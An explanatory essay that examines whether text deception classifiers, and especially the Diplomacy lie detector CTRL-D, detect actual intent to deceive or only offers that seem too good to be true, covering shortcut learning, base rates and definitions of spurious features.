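# Testing whether deception classifiers detect deception or only offers that look too good to be true

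## What a deception classifier does, and the worry about generous offers

A deception classifier is a computer model that scores how likely a message or conversation is to be deceptive. Researchers have collected training examples from hotel reviews, court transcripts and essays in which people argued against their own opinions (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, 2025). Negotiation games are another source, because players lie often enough to study and their lies are harmless.

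Suppose that in two games of Diplomacy, a board game about alliances in Europe before the First World War, the French player sends the English player the same message: "Send your fleet from the Channel into Belgium this autumn. My army in Picardy will support you, and I want nothing for it." The offer is very generous because Belgium is one of the territories players compete to control. In the first game, the French player plans to give the support. In the second, the French player wants to keep the English fleet busy and has no intention of helping.

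A classifier that receives only the text will give these two messages the same score, because they are identical, so it will flag both or neither. The offer value, meaning how much England would gain if France kept the offer, is also the same in both games. To tell the messages apart, the classifier needs other information. One French player may have broken a promise two turns ago, or told Germany something that contradicts the offer to England. Both would be evidence of intention, meaning evidence about whether the sender plans to keep the offer. The boards may also differ, so that one French player has a strong incentive to betray (a lot to gain by making the offer and then breaking it) and the other has hardly any.

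### Deception and error

For a classifier, deception means trying to make someone believe something the sender thinks is false. Philosophers usually also require the attempt to succeed. Under the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a lie that the listener sees through is still a lie, but it hasn't deceived anyone. A classifier has to score a message before anyone knows whether it will work, so it makes sense to have it detect the attempt.

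Someone who passes on a false report in good faith is mistaken but has not lied. A person can also lie by saying something that turns out to be true. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry discusses, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes this is untrue, but the comrade happens to be there. Velutharambath and colleagues base their definition of deception on what the writer believes, not on whether the statement is true, so a person who writes that the Earth goes round the Sun while believing otherwise is writing deceptively.

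Lying and breaking a promise are easy to confuse when the message is an offer, because an offer is a statement about what the sender will do later. A French player who sincerely promises support and then changes their mind has broken a promise but hasn't lied. If the player was planning a betrayal when they made the promise, they lied, even if they later lost their nerve and gave the support.

### How a BERT-style classifier learns

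Many deception classifiers start from BERT, a language model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained at Google on about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia. They hid some of the words and trained the model to predict them from the text on either side. This produced a general-purpose language model. To turn it into a deception classifier, researchers fine-tune it, which means training it again, much more briefly, on messages that people have labelled honest or deceptive.

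Fine-tuning begins with turning text into a vector, a list of numbers. The program cuts the message into words and pieces of words and puts a special marker in front. The model's layers compute a vector for each piece, mixing in information from all the others. In the smaller version of BERT, each vector has 768 numbers. The vector at the marker's position, *C*, represents the whole message.

The next step turns that vector into a score. A small output layer, the only new part, multiplies *C* by a table of weights *W* that has one row for "honest" and one for "deceptive". A standard function called softmax then converts the two results into probabilities that add up to one:

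*p* = softmax(*C W*ᵀ)

The score is the probability the model gives to "deceptive". The program compares it with the human label by computing a loss, −log *p*(correct label), which is small when the model gave the right label a high probability. If a person labelled the message deceptive, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a score of 0.2 gives a loss of about 1.61. The program works out how each weight contributed to the loss and shifts all the weights, including the roughly 110 million that came with BERT, slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. Then it moves on to the next batch. Devlin and colleagues went through the data three times for most of their classification tasks, and an hour on one of Google's specialised processors was enough to repeat any of their results.

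The design is old for the field but still in use, mainly because it is fast. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) gives a time of 10 to 70 milliseconds per decision for specialised models of this general sort, compared with half a second to five seconds for a large language model that writes out an answer.

The loss measures agreement with the labels, and no step in this procedure defines deception. The classifier can therefore reduce its loss by using any pattern in the text that correlates with the label "deceptive", whether or not the pattern has anything to do with the sender's plans.

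### Why 95% accuracy can mean nothing

Lies are rare in most conversation, even in Diplomacy. In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025) count 842 lies among 17,289 messages from twelve games whose players marked their own lies. The base rate, or share of all messages that are deceptive, is therefore just under 5%. A program that labeled every message honest would be right 95% of the time but detect no lies.

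Precision and recall are more useful. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are deceptive, and recall is the share of deceptive messages that the classifier flags. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which stays close to the lower of the two. The invented counts below are for 1,000 messages, 50 of them lies.

| | Program that flags nothing | Classifier that flags 60 messages |
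|---|---|---|
| Lies flagged | 0 | 30 |
| Lies missed | 50 | 20 |
| Honest messages flagged | 0 | 30 |
| Honest messages passed | 950 | 920 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| Precision | undefined | 50% |
| Recall | 0% | 60% |
| F1 | 0 | 0.55 |

Both have the same accuracy, but only one is useful. For comparison, flagging messages by coin toss would catch about half the lies, but only 5% of the flags would be correct, giving an F1 of about 0.09.

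Precision also depends heavily on the base rate. Suppose the classifier in the right-hand column still catches 60% of lies and wrongly flags about 3% of honest messages, but half the messages in the test set are now lies. Its precision rises from 50% to about 95%, even though the classifier hasn't improved. Precision measured on a test set built with equal numbers of lies and honest messages is therefore a poor guide to how often a flag will be right in ordinary use.

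### Shortcut learning

A shortcut is a simple cue that predicts the label in the training data and that a classifier relies on more than the cue justifies. The classifier then fails on inputs where the cue no longer predicts the label. The best-known examples come from natural language inference, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) examined how paid workers created the standard training sets for this task. The workers read a sentence and wrote three more: one that must be true given the first, one that might be, and one that cannot be. They wrote quickly and fell into habits, such as using negation to make a contradiction. Given a sentence about a woman selling bamboo sticks on a loading dock, one worker wrote that she was *not* taking money for any of them.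 As a result, words such as "nobody", "never" and "nothing" became strong signs of contradiction across the collection. On one of these sets, a simple word-counting classifier chose the right label out of three 67% of the time, even though it received only the worker's sentence and so could not judge whether it followed from the original. Always guessing the most common label would have been right 34% of the time.

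That result is about the data. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested what a BERT model trained on such data does. They suspected that it used a different shortcut, answering that the second sentence follows from the first whenever every word of the second appears in the first. This rule usually works. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" does imply "The actor paid the judge". But the rule gives the same answer when the first sentence is "The actor was paid by the judge", where it is wrong. The training set had 2,158 examples that fit the rule and only 261 that went against it, so they generated test sentences on which the rule fails. BERT does well on the ordinary test for this task, but it got 0% right when the two sentences differed only in swapping subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

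McCoy and colleagues think BERT's failures with word order come largely from its training data, which rarely required the model to use word order. Other researchers had shown that BERT can tell subjects from objects when a task requires it, and adding examples like those it got wrong to the training set made the failures less severe.

These are old results about an old model, but more recent work still finds the shortcuts. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, trained BERT and its successor RoBERTa on the same kind of data and found that both still relied on overlapping words. They also found that a cue can be present in the data without the model using it. For example, the word "never" nearly triples the odds that a sentence pair is a contradiction, but a given model may not depend on it. They tested ten cues by editing them out of the text and checking how the predictions changed.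 Nine influenced BERT, but only six influenced RoBERTa.

Deception classifiers may well have the same problem. Velutharambath and colleagues asked people to argue for statements that they did or did not believe, then tested a range of models on the resulting texts. Models that had done well on some older deception datasets performed close to chance. The researchers suspect that the earlier successes came largely from quirks in how each dataset was made. This makes a good score on a single dataset less reassuring, but it does not show that lies in a negotiation are undetectable, because the texts were essays, with no prior interaction and nobody to betray.

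### The rules of Diplomacy

Most of the evidence about deceptive offers comes from the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players each control one of the Great Powers. The board has 34 provinces called supply centres, and a player who controls 18 of them wins. After every autumn turn, each player adds or removes armies and fleets to match the number of centres they hold.

Before each turn, the players negotiate, mostly in private. Under Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), they may say anything they wish, and no agreement binds them. Each player then writes orders in secret and everyone reveals them at the same time, so the victim of a false promise has already committed to a move before discovering the lie. In one of the rulebook's examples, Russia falsely tells Germany that a Russian army will leave Prussia. The army stays, so two German units that were supposed to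 move up one behind the other can't move.

Players need promises because all units are equally strong, so a single unit cannot push another out of a province. A second unit, which may belong to another player, has to support the attack by giving up its own move to add its strength. The support order has to match the attack exactly. A legal order also stands even if the player wrote it by mistake, so a player can break an honest promise by accident.

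Suppose a German army is holding Belgium when the French player offers to help England take it. If the English fleet attacks alone, it is one against one and the attack fails. With support from the French army in Picardy, it is two against one, so the Germans have to retreat or disband and England gains a supply centre. If the French player is lying, the fleet spends the autumn failing to get into Belgium when it could have sailed for Brest, a French supply centre on the same stretch of water. The French player's incentive to betray England is that Brest stays safe and the army in Picardy is free to do something else that turn.

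### The worry

A classifier trained on messages like this one may learn to react only to the generosity of the offer. The classifier described earlier flagged 60 of 1,000 messages. If exactly 60 of the 1,000 contained a very generous offer, and half of those 60 were lies, the rule "flag every very generous offer" would produce the same counts, precision, recall and F1 without using any evidence about what a particular sender meant to do. The scores therefore cannot show whether the classifier has learned more than the rule. The rule still has some value, since its flags are right ten times as often as flags placed at random. Deciding when such a cue is fair evidence and when it is a shortcut requires a separate argument.

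The difference matters a great deal to the people using the classifier, because under the one-line rule all 30 false alarms fall on players who made a generous offer and meant it, and all 20 missed lies are ordinary-looking offers. A recipient who trusts the flags will turn down good allies, in a game where nobody survives long without help. A liar who works out what triggers the flag can avoid it by promising a little less. The concern is practical, since Wongkamjan and colleagues built their Diplomacy lie detector, CTRL-D, around offers that sound too good to be true. In a test of 1,000 messages, the one honest message it flagged was a proposal whose sender could have gained by breaking it but kept it anyway.

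## A Diplomacy lie detector built around offers that are too good to be true

Wongkamjan and colleagues built CTRL-D, a lie detector for Diplomacy. It adds three numbers to an ordinary BERT-style classifier: how much the recipient would gain if the sender kept the bargain, how much the recipient would lose if the sender broke it, and how much a treacherous sender would gain if the recipient went along. The numbers come from CICERO, a Diplomacy-playing program that Meta introduced in 2022. CTRL-D stands for "CounTerfactual RL against Deception", and RL is reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind CICERO's estimates.

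DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded the work. Its *Friction for Accountability in Conversational Transactions* programme responds to a concern that people accept AI output uncritically because the products are so easy to use. The programme looks for ways to add friction, meaning prompts that make people stop and think. In Diplomacy, flagging a suspicious message would give the player a reason to reread it before committing any units.

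### From message to proposal

A program must identify the moves in an offer before it can estimate what the offer is worth. CTRL-D identifies them by translating the message into Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), a notation for who does what to whom. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), the same group's study of how CICERO persuades and deceives, had already used AMR to extract moves from Diplomacy messages.

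In the main example from the CTRL-D paper, Austria writes to Italy: "Help, Turkey will definitely attack me in Serbia, please support hold!" The parser turns this into a proposal that an Italian unit support the Austrian unit in Serbia, which will stay where it is. A proposal consists of the orders the sender wants from the recipient and the orders the sender promises to give. Many messages contain neither, since players also chat, complain and make excuses.

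### Bait, Switch and Edge

CICERO includes a value function that takes the board position and a set of orders for the coming turn, and estimates how well a given player will do. The orders can be hypothetical, so researchers can change one player's orders, leave the rest alone and see how the estimate changes. This is the "counterfactual" part of the name.

In the formulas below, *i* is the recipient and *j* is the sender. Hats mark the orders named in the proposal. The sender asks the recipient to play âᵢ and promises to play âⱼ. The recipient would play aᵢ without the proposal, and the sender might play aⱼ instead of keeping the promise. The functions uᵢ and uⱼ give CICERO's estimates for the two players.

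Bait: U₁ = uᵢ(âᵢ, âⱼ) − uᵢ(aᵢ, âⱼ)

Switch: U₂ = uᵢ(âᵢ, âⱼ) − uᵢ(âᵢ, aⱼ)

Edge: U₃ = uⱼ(âᵢ, aⱼ) − uⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ)

Bait, or the offer value, is how much better the recipient does by following the proposal than by sticking to their own plan, assuming the sender is honest. Switch is how much the recipient loses if they follow the proposal and the sender then breaks the promise. Edge is how much better a sender who breaks the promise does if the recipient follows the proposal than if they don't. The terms come from the bait-and-switch scam.

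Suppose France offers to support an English fleet into Belgium. Without the offer, England would sail for Brest. If France doesn't give the support, it would instead march its army from Picardy to Burgundy. The values in this table are invented.

| English fleet | French army | Value to England | Value to France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks Belgium | Supports the attack | 0.24 | not used |
| Sails to Brest | Orders support for Belgium | 0.19 | not used |
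| Attacks Belgium | Marches to Burgundy | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Sails to Brest | Marches to Burgundy | not used | 0.13 |

Bait is 0.24 − 0.19 = 0.05, so the offer is attractive. Switch is 0.24 − 0.14 = 0.10, so England would lose twice as much by trusting a liar as it would gain from an honest offer. Edge is 0.18 − 0.13 = 0.05, because France keeps Brest when the English fleet goes to Belgium.

None of the formulas uses the value in the top right-hand cell, which is how well France does if it keeps its word. France would do better by helping England if that value were 0.20, and by betraying England and marching to Burgundy if it were 0.15, but Bait, Switch and Edge would be the same in both cases. Edge comes closest to measuring the incentive to betray, but it only shows that a liar profits from being believed, and an honest ally might profit even more.

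The result also depends on which alternatives go into the formulas. Wongkamjan and colleagues draw aᵢ from CICERO's policy, the part of the program that chooses moves. They describe aⱼ only as a different move the sender might use to take advantage of the recipient. A more damaging betrayal would give a higher Switch.

Austria's plea to Italy has a reported Bait of 0.054, Switch of 0.102 and Edge of 0.011. Italy planned to attack Vienna, and the betrayal considered was an Austrian attack on Trieste. The message doesn't sound generous, since Austria is asking for help. It counts as a tempting offer because CICERO estimates that Italy would do better by helping than by attacking, provided Austria stays put. An offer can therefore be too good to be true by CICERO's estimates without the effusive wording people associate with scams.

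### The network and its training data

In the last step, CTRL-D appends Bait, Switch and Edge to BERT's 768-number vector for the message. A small three-layer network then converts the resulting 771 numbers into a score between 0 and 1. Wongkamjan and colleagues trained the network for ten passes through the data.

The text input is a single message, so the classifier has no access to the sender's earlier promises or to what the sender told other players.

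Peskov, Cheng and colleagues (2020) collected the labels for *It Takes Two to Lie* from twelve games in which players marked their own lies. Wongkamjan and colleagues trained on 344 messages whose proposals experts had written out by hand, and on another 1,500 that their parser processed automatically. The 344 messages included 59 lies and only 28 proposals, so they provided very few examples for learning how the three numbers relate to lying.

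For the test, they took 1,000 of the remaining messages, 80 of which were lies. They write that they did this "without any further selection", but about 5% of the messages in the whole dataset are lies, so a random sample should have had around 50, and it would be very unlikely to get 80 by chance. They may have sampled whole conversations, in which lies cluster. The extra lies raise precision slightly. With the same error rates and 5% lies, it would fall from 95% to about 92%.

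### Results on 1,000 messages

CTRL-D had a precision of 0.950 and a recall of 0.238. With 80 lies in the test, this means it flagged 20 messages, 19 of which were lies. It missed the other 61 lies and wrongly flagged one of the 920 honest messages.

Twenty flags are too few to estimate precision closely. If the flags are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for 19 correct flags out of 20 runs from about 76% to 99% (Wilson's method). CTRL-D could be wrong about one flag in four over the long run and still produce this result by luck. The interval for recall runs from about 16% to 34%. Both intervals should probably be wider, because messages from the same player or game are not independent. The training and test messages come from the same twelve games, and Wongkamjan and colleagues do not describe holding any game or player out of training, so some of the accuracy could come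 from the way particular people write when they lie.

For comparison, they tested the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1, without training it on the labelled lies. In Direct Judgment, they prompted Llama with the board, the messages and the orders that CICERO predicted for the sender, and asked whether the sender was being deceptive. In Alignment Judgment, Llama compared each predicted order with what the sender had promised, and the program flagged the message if at least as many orders conflicted as agreed. The counts in the last column are whole numbers that fit the published rates.

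| | Precision | Recall | Correct flags out of all flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL-D | 0.950 | 0.238 | 19 of 20 |
| CTRL-D, proposals corrected by hand | 0.960 | 0.300 | 24 of 25 |
| CTRL-D with RoBERTa instead of BERT | 0.767 | 0.413 | 33 of 43 |
| Llama, Direct Judgment | 0.095 | 0.551 | 43 of 455 |
| Llama, Alignment Judgment | 0.147 | 0.065 | 5 of 34 |
| Llama, Alignment Judgment with step-by-step reasoning | 0.094 | 0.288 | 23 of 245 |
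| Llama, given Bait, Switch and Edge | 0.081 | 0.575 | 46 of 568 |

Llama had a recall of 0.551, but it flagged 45.5% of all messages. It caught 43 lies, while picking 455 messages at random would have caught about 36. When the researchers added Bait, Switch and Edge to the prompt, Llama's precision fell to 0.081, about what random flagging would give in a test set with 8% lies.

Wongkamjan and colleagues attribute many of Llama's errors to relying heavily on CICERO's predicted orders. A Diplomacy player usually has several reasonable moves, so an honest promise can easily differ from the prediction. Llama also misread some of the orders. When CICERO predicted that a French army would stay in Munich, Llama misinterpreted this as an attack on Germany and flagged France as contradicting itself.

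CTRL-D clearly does better than Llama 3.1 8B, but we can't tell why from this comparison. CTRL-D was trained on labelled lies from the same games and Llama wasn't, so the advantage could come from the training, the three numbers or both. Llama is also a small model from 2024, so we can't infer much from its failure about what the best models could do now. Human players are a more useful comparison. When recipients marked the messages they suspected, their precision was 0.252 and their recall 0.203. CTRL-D caught about the same share of lies with far fewer false alarms.

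### The test on Meta's games

The second test used games from webdiplomacy.net. Meta gave the researchers access to 40,000 of them, with 13 million messages from human players and CICERO. Nobody had marked the lies in these games, so the researchers ran the detectors and then had people check the flagged messages. CTRL-D flagged 1.4% of messages, and the reviewers judged 72.7% of its flags to be correct. Llama flagged 6.6% under Alignment Judgment, and the reviewers judged 28.2% of those flags to be correct. Under Direct Judgment it flagged 41.3%, too many to check.

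The drop from 95% to 73% may be smaller or larger than it looks, because Wongkamjan and colleagues don't state how many flags the reviewers checked. The 73% could be 8 correct flags out of 11 or 16 out of 22. If it was 8 out of 11, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% to 90%.

The two tests also measure different things. In the first, the label records what the sender said about their own honesty. In the second, reviewers looked at the earlier messages and compared the sender's promise with their final orders. This identifies broken promises, so an honest change of mind would count as deception. Bait, Switch and Edge describe how tempting it is to break a promise, so they might predict broken promises quite well but be much worse at identifying promises that were insincere from the start.

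Reviewers checked only the messages CTRL-D flagged, so the test can't measure recall. It also doesn't show how often players in these games broke promises that CTRL-D passed. Without that rate, nobody can tell how much better CTRL-D's flags are than randomly flagging proposals.

The messages CTRL-D flags are the kind it was built to catch. In one, Austria offers to support a move into Kiel in exchange for support into Bulgaria, then doesn't give its support. In another, Russia asks Austria to leave Serbia and promises to pull its own units back afterwards. CTRL-D caught this lie and Llama missed it. Wongkamjan and colleagues call the deal an "unfair exchange". But CTRL-D missed a false German promise to move an army from Kiel to Munich because of a parser error, while Llama caught it.

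### Missed lies and the single false alarm

Of the 61 lies that CTRL-D missed in the first test, 41 contained no proposal that the parser could extract. Without a proposal, CTRL-D has no orders to put into its formulas and can use only the text. Wongkamjan and colleagues had sorted the lies by keyword, and according to an earlier version of the paper, all 41 fell outside their "deceptive moves" category. That category covers messages with words such as "support", "attack" or "convoy", and accounts for 286 of the 842 lies in the dataset. Many of the rest are remarks like "I can settle for survival. Deal.", which contain little that a detector based on the value of moves can use.

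The parser had produced faulty proposals for the other 20 missed lies. When the researchers corrected these by hand and ran the classifier again, it caught five of the lies, raising recall to 0.300. It still missed the other 15, even though Bait, Switch and Edge now described the right moves. Better parsing would help, but it would not solve most of the problem.

The only false alarm was a message from Germany to Russia. Germany said that Austria had asked for help putting pressure on Warsaw and that it had no intention of helping. It suggested that Russia attack Galicia and promised not to interfere if Russia kept its Baltic fleet busy defending Sweden against England. Germany kept its word even though betrayal might have brought a short-term gain. This makes the message a cue-conflict case, in which the temptation to betray suggests a lie but the message is labeled honest. A classifier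 that simply flagged tempting betrayals would make this mistake, but a careful human adviser might too, so one example can't distinguish between them.

The number of honest messages that offered the same temptation without being flagged would be more telling, but the paper doesn't give it. If there were dozens, CTRL-D must have used something other than the temptation to tell them apart from the lies. If there were only one or two, its single false alarm shows hardly anything.

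### What the classifier may have learned

CTRL-D can do better than a pure text classifier on identical messages when the board positions differ, since one sender may have more to gain from a betrayal than the other. If the positions are also the same, the scores will be the same, because CICERO's estimates depend only on the board and the orders that the researchers feed in. The three numbers measure how appealing the offer is and how much the sender would gain from deceit, not whether the sender plans to deceive.

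In an appendix to the published version, Wongkamjan and colleagues raise the concern that a BERT-based classifier might learn to flag offers that seem too good to be true "rather than truly understanding deception". They reply that simple rules based on Bait, Switch and Edge did badly in preliminary experiments. One rule flagged a message when all three numbers exceeded set thresholds, and had a precision of 0.140 and a recall of 0.429. The other flagged a message when a weighted sum of the numbers was high enough, and had a precision of 0.250 and a recall of 0.214.

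These results count against the simplest version of the worry. If CTRL-D only applied thresholds to the three numbers, a threshold rule should have come closer to its precision. But the argument has two weaknesses. First, the rules seem to have been tested differently, since a recall of 0.429 matches 6 lies out of 14 but no whole number out of 80. Second, the researchers don't explain how they chose the thresholds and weights. A trained network could find combinations that these rules can't express, such as a high Switch that matters only when Bait is also high.

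The reply also doesn't address shortcuts in the text. A player who makes a very attractive offer will often describe it in attractive terms, so BERT may pick up generosity from the wording without input from CICERO. It may also pick up phrasing that happens to accompany lies in these twelve games. Showing that the three numbers are a poor detector by themselves doesn't rule out either shortcut, and if anything it suggests that much of the classifier's performance comes from the text.

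The experiment with RoBERTa, BERT's successor, supports the same conclusion. Wongkamjan and colleagues swapped it in and changed nothing else in the system. The detector then caught about 33 lies instead of 19, but raised about ten false alarms instead of one. Changing how the program represents the text therefore changed the results a great deal, even though the three numbers stayed the same. The researchers say they are unsure why precision fell. They report only one result for each version, so some of the difference may be chance variation between training runs.

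A network could also treat any message with a parsed proposal as suspicious. Lies made up 17% of the 344 training messages with hand-written annotations, compared with 5% of the full dataset. Whether the network can easily use this cue depends on what it receives in place of Bait, Switch and Edge when there is no proposal, which the paper does not specify. Three zeros would be a strong hint that the message has no proposal.

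One result suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran CTRL-D on a test set containing only messages that explicitly proposed moves, so the presence of a proposal couldn't help it identify lies. Precision was 0.868 and recall was 0.413, so the classifier seems able to separate honest proposals from deceptive ones to a useful extent. How impressive this is depends on the share of lies in that test set, which they don't report.

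Researchers can find out what each input contributes with an ablation, in which they remove one input, retrain the model and compare the results. The paper includes no version of CTRL-D trained on the text alone, and no network trained on the three numbers alone. Wongkamjan and colleagues call the Llama tests "language only" baselines, but the prompts also contained the board and CICERO's predicted orders. We therefore don't know how much of CTRL-D's performance comes from the text and how much comes from the numbers.

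The researchers nevertheless make strong claims for the numbers. On a University of Maryland project page, they write that giving classifiers information about what the sender has to gain "dramatically improves" their ability to detect deception. On a separate page about the paper, Wongkamjan and colleagues say that the combined system exposes hidden strategies that language-only models would miss. Both claims may be true, but testing them requires comparing results with and without the numbers. The paper makes that comparison only in the Llama experiment, where adding the numbers lowered precision. This is weak evidence against the claims, because an untrained model has no baseline for judging whether a Switch of 0.10 is high or low.

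### The case for a precise but incomplete warning

Wongkamjan and colleagues say they aimed to flag possible deception so that players would stop and think, rather than to get the best F1. Rare, reliable flags suit that purpose. Someone using CTRL-D on 1,000 messages would see 20 warnings, nearly all correct. With Llama under Direct Judgment, they would see 455, mostly false, and would soon start ignoring them. Since players' own suspicions are right only about a quarter of the time, even a detector that misses three lies in four could improve their judgement.

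This is a good argument for precision, even if CTRL-D relies on a shortcut. A player who pauses over a tempting proposal from someone with a motive to betray loses only a minute, and may notice something the classifier had no access to. The flag doesn't have to prove that the sender is lying, but a tool that automatically rejected offers or labelled people as liars would need much stronger evidence.

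Low recall is a problem when people treat the lack of a warning as reassurance. Of the 980 messages that CTRL-D didn't flag, 61 (about 6%) were lies, compared with 8% of the whole test set. An unflagged message is therefore only slightly safer than an unchecked one, and a player who relaxed whenever there was no warning could end up worse off than without the detector.

It isn't known whether players would react this way, because the researchers haven't tested CTRL-D in live games, a limitation they list in the paper. In *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (2025), much of the same group showed players CICERO's advice in a dozen games that included both novices and experienced players. Some of the advice helped novices compete with experienced opponents, but it covered which moves to make and what to write, and did not include warnings about lies.

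The published version of the CTRL-D paper appeared in July 2025, five months after the first draft. It added the simple rules, the RoBERTa test, the proposals-only test and the comparison with human suspicion. At the end of November 2026, senior author Jordan Boyd-Graber's publication list at the University of Maryland included no 2026 papers presenting a new deception detector.

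## Deciding when a generous offer is evidence and when it is a shortcut

Any test of a deception classifier has to start by defining failure. "It reacts to generous offers" is too vague a definition, because a generous message usually differs from an ordinary one in several ways, and a classifier could respond to any of them.

When the French player offers support into Belgium, the phrase "I want nothing for it" may be a wording cue, a phrase that players tend to use when they lie. A classifier might instead respond to the value of the offer, the incentive to betray, or evidence of intention, and it needs different information for each.

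| | What it depends on | Can a model compute it from the message alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Wording cues | The text | Yes |
| Offer value | The proposed orders and the board | Roughly, from the territories and promises in the text |
| Incentive to betray | The board and the sender's other options | Hardly at all |
| Evidence of intention | The sender's record and other messages | Only if the message contradicts itself or gives the plan away |

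A text-only model can learn that Belgium is a supply centre and that support into a supply centre is usually worth having. That estimate is an average over many boards, and it will be wrong on a board where England would lose Belgium again the next turn. Bait, Switch and Edge help CTRL-D assess offer value and incentive, but not intention.

### How much suspicion a generous offer justifies

Suppose that 5% of messages are lies, and that 40% of lies and 10% of honest messages contain a generous offer. These invented rates give the following counts for 1,000 messages.

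| | Lies | Honest messages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generous offer | 20 | 95 | 115 |
| No generous offer | 30 | 855 | 885 |

Bayes' rule gives the chance that a generous offer is a lie:

P(lie | generous) = (0.40 × 0.05) / (0.40 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) = 0.020 / 0.115 ≈ 17%

A message with a generous offer has a 20 in 115 chance of being a lie, or about 17%. For the other messages, the chance is 30 in 885, or about 3%. Generosity is therefore evidence of deception, and a classifier that ignored it would waste information. But 95 of the 115 generous offers are honest, and 60% of the lies don't contain one.

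The same calculation is shorter in odds. Before anyone looks at the offer, the odds of a lie are 1 to 19. Generous offers are four times as common among lies as among honest messages, so a generous offer justifies multiplying the odds by four, the likelihood ratio, which makes them 4 to 19. A classifier with no other evidence should therefore give a generous offer a score of about 0.17, the probability that matches those odds, and one that gives it 0.8 is treating the cue as a shortcut.

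A score of 0.8 could easily come from the training data. If half the training messages are lies and the other rates stay the same, 80% of the generous offers are lies. If a classifier learns this correctly and is then used on ordinary conversation without adjusting for the lower base rate, it will overestimate the probability that any generous offer is a lie.

In the test on 1,000 messages, CTRL-D flagged lies at about 220 times the rate it flagged honest messages, a likelihood ratio of about 220. That figure is very uncertain, since a second false alarm would have halved it, but it is still far higher than the ratio of a cue at four. If CTRL-D relies on generosity, it must be using a much rarer and more specific pattern than "this is a good offer".

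### Competing definitions of a shortcut

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose the strictest definition of a spurious correlation. They argue that in a language understanding task, no single simple feature should carry any information about the label. If two labels are equally common, each should be equally likely given any one word. The word "amazing" usually appears in positive film reviews, but a competent reader knows that it can also appear in sarcastic or negated sentences and works out the meaning from the whole. On this view, the correlation between "amazing" and praise is spurious, and so is any other correlation between a single simple feature and a label.

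They also explain how such correlations get into data. Suppose a writer who has put "amazing" into a negative review discards the review with probability *r* and starts again. Then 1/(2 − *r*) of the reviews containing "amazing" are positive, which is two thirds if the writer discards half of those negative reviews. Collecting more reviews from the same writers makes the bias easier to detect but doesn't remove it.

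Their test for an artifact compares the observed share *p̂* of examples with a given label, among the *n* examples containing a feature, with the share *p*₀ expected if the feature carried no information:

*z* = (*p̂* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*)

For the generous offers above, *p̂* is 0.174, *p*₀ is 0.05 and *n* is 115, so *z* is about 6.1. Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words in a standard inference dataset and used a threshold corrected for that many tests, which works out at about 5. Generosity would exceed that threshold, as did many unremarkable words in their data, including "for", "to" and "near". These weak correlations also affected models. When the researchers gave a trained model single words as input, the words most strongly tied to a label raised that label's probability by 8 to 15 percentage points more than the words least tied to it.

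Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, object that this definition lumps together two kinds of feature. Replacing "Spielberg" with another director's name in a film review doesn't change whether the review is positive, so a model should ignore the name. Removing "not" from a sentence often does change the right answer, so a model has to use it, though never by itself. They separate the two with a pair of probabilities:

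- The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if the feature were replaced, among examples that have both the feature and the label.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label, among examples that have neither.

"Spielberg" scores low on both. "Not" scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency, which makes it relevant but insufficient.

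The right test for reliance on a feature depends on whether the feature is relevant to the label. If it is irrelevant, a researcher can change it and see whether the prediction changes. Changing a relevant feature often *should* change the prediction, so the researcher has to keep the feature fixed and vary the label, which means changing other things in the text. Those changes can cause errors too. Joshi and colleagues tested RoBERTa on sentence pairs that share most of their words, but where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. It got 94% right on pairs from an ordinary test set and 56% on pairs that McCoy and colleagues constructed, which use grammar that is rare in the training data. The lower score therefore overstates how much the model relies on shared words.

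Removing a relevant feature also hurts accuracy. When Joshi and colleagues removed information about shared words from the model's internal representation, its accuracy on the hard cases fell sharply. Removing a meaningless punctuation cue that they had planted made little difference. A deception classifier that had lost all sensitivity to generosity might likewise be worse at detecting deception.

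*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) uses a toy grammar for restaurant reviews to show how demanding the strict definition is. Every part of the sentence becomes uninformative only when the proportions of foods, negations and adjectives balance exactly. Almost any feature of real text will correlate with the label, so someone who knows the task has to decide which correlations are a threat. Ravuru and Srivastava, for example, found no exploited shortcuts in sentiment tasks.

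### Applying the definitions to lies

The strict definition doesn't suit deception very well. It assumes that a competent reader can work out the label from the whole text, but two identical Diplomacy messages can have different labels. It would also count a record of broken promises as an artifact, because it is a single feature that predicts lying. Gardner and colleagues accept that using the word "amazing" helps if the goal is accurate classification, and object to it only when the goal is to measure understanding. A player who wants a warning about France mostly cares about accuracy.

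The probabilities of necessity and sufficiency have a different problem because they describe how the label changes when the text changes. A French player planning a betrayal would still be lying with a slightly less generous offer. Read literally, the definitions therefore make generosity as irrelevant as a director's name, even though, by Bayes' rule, it can be informative.

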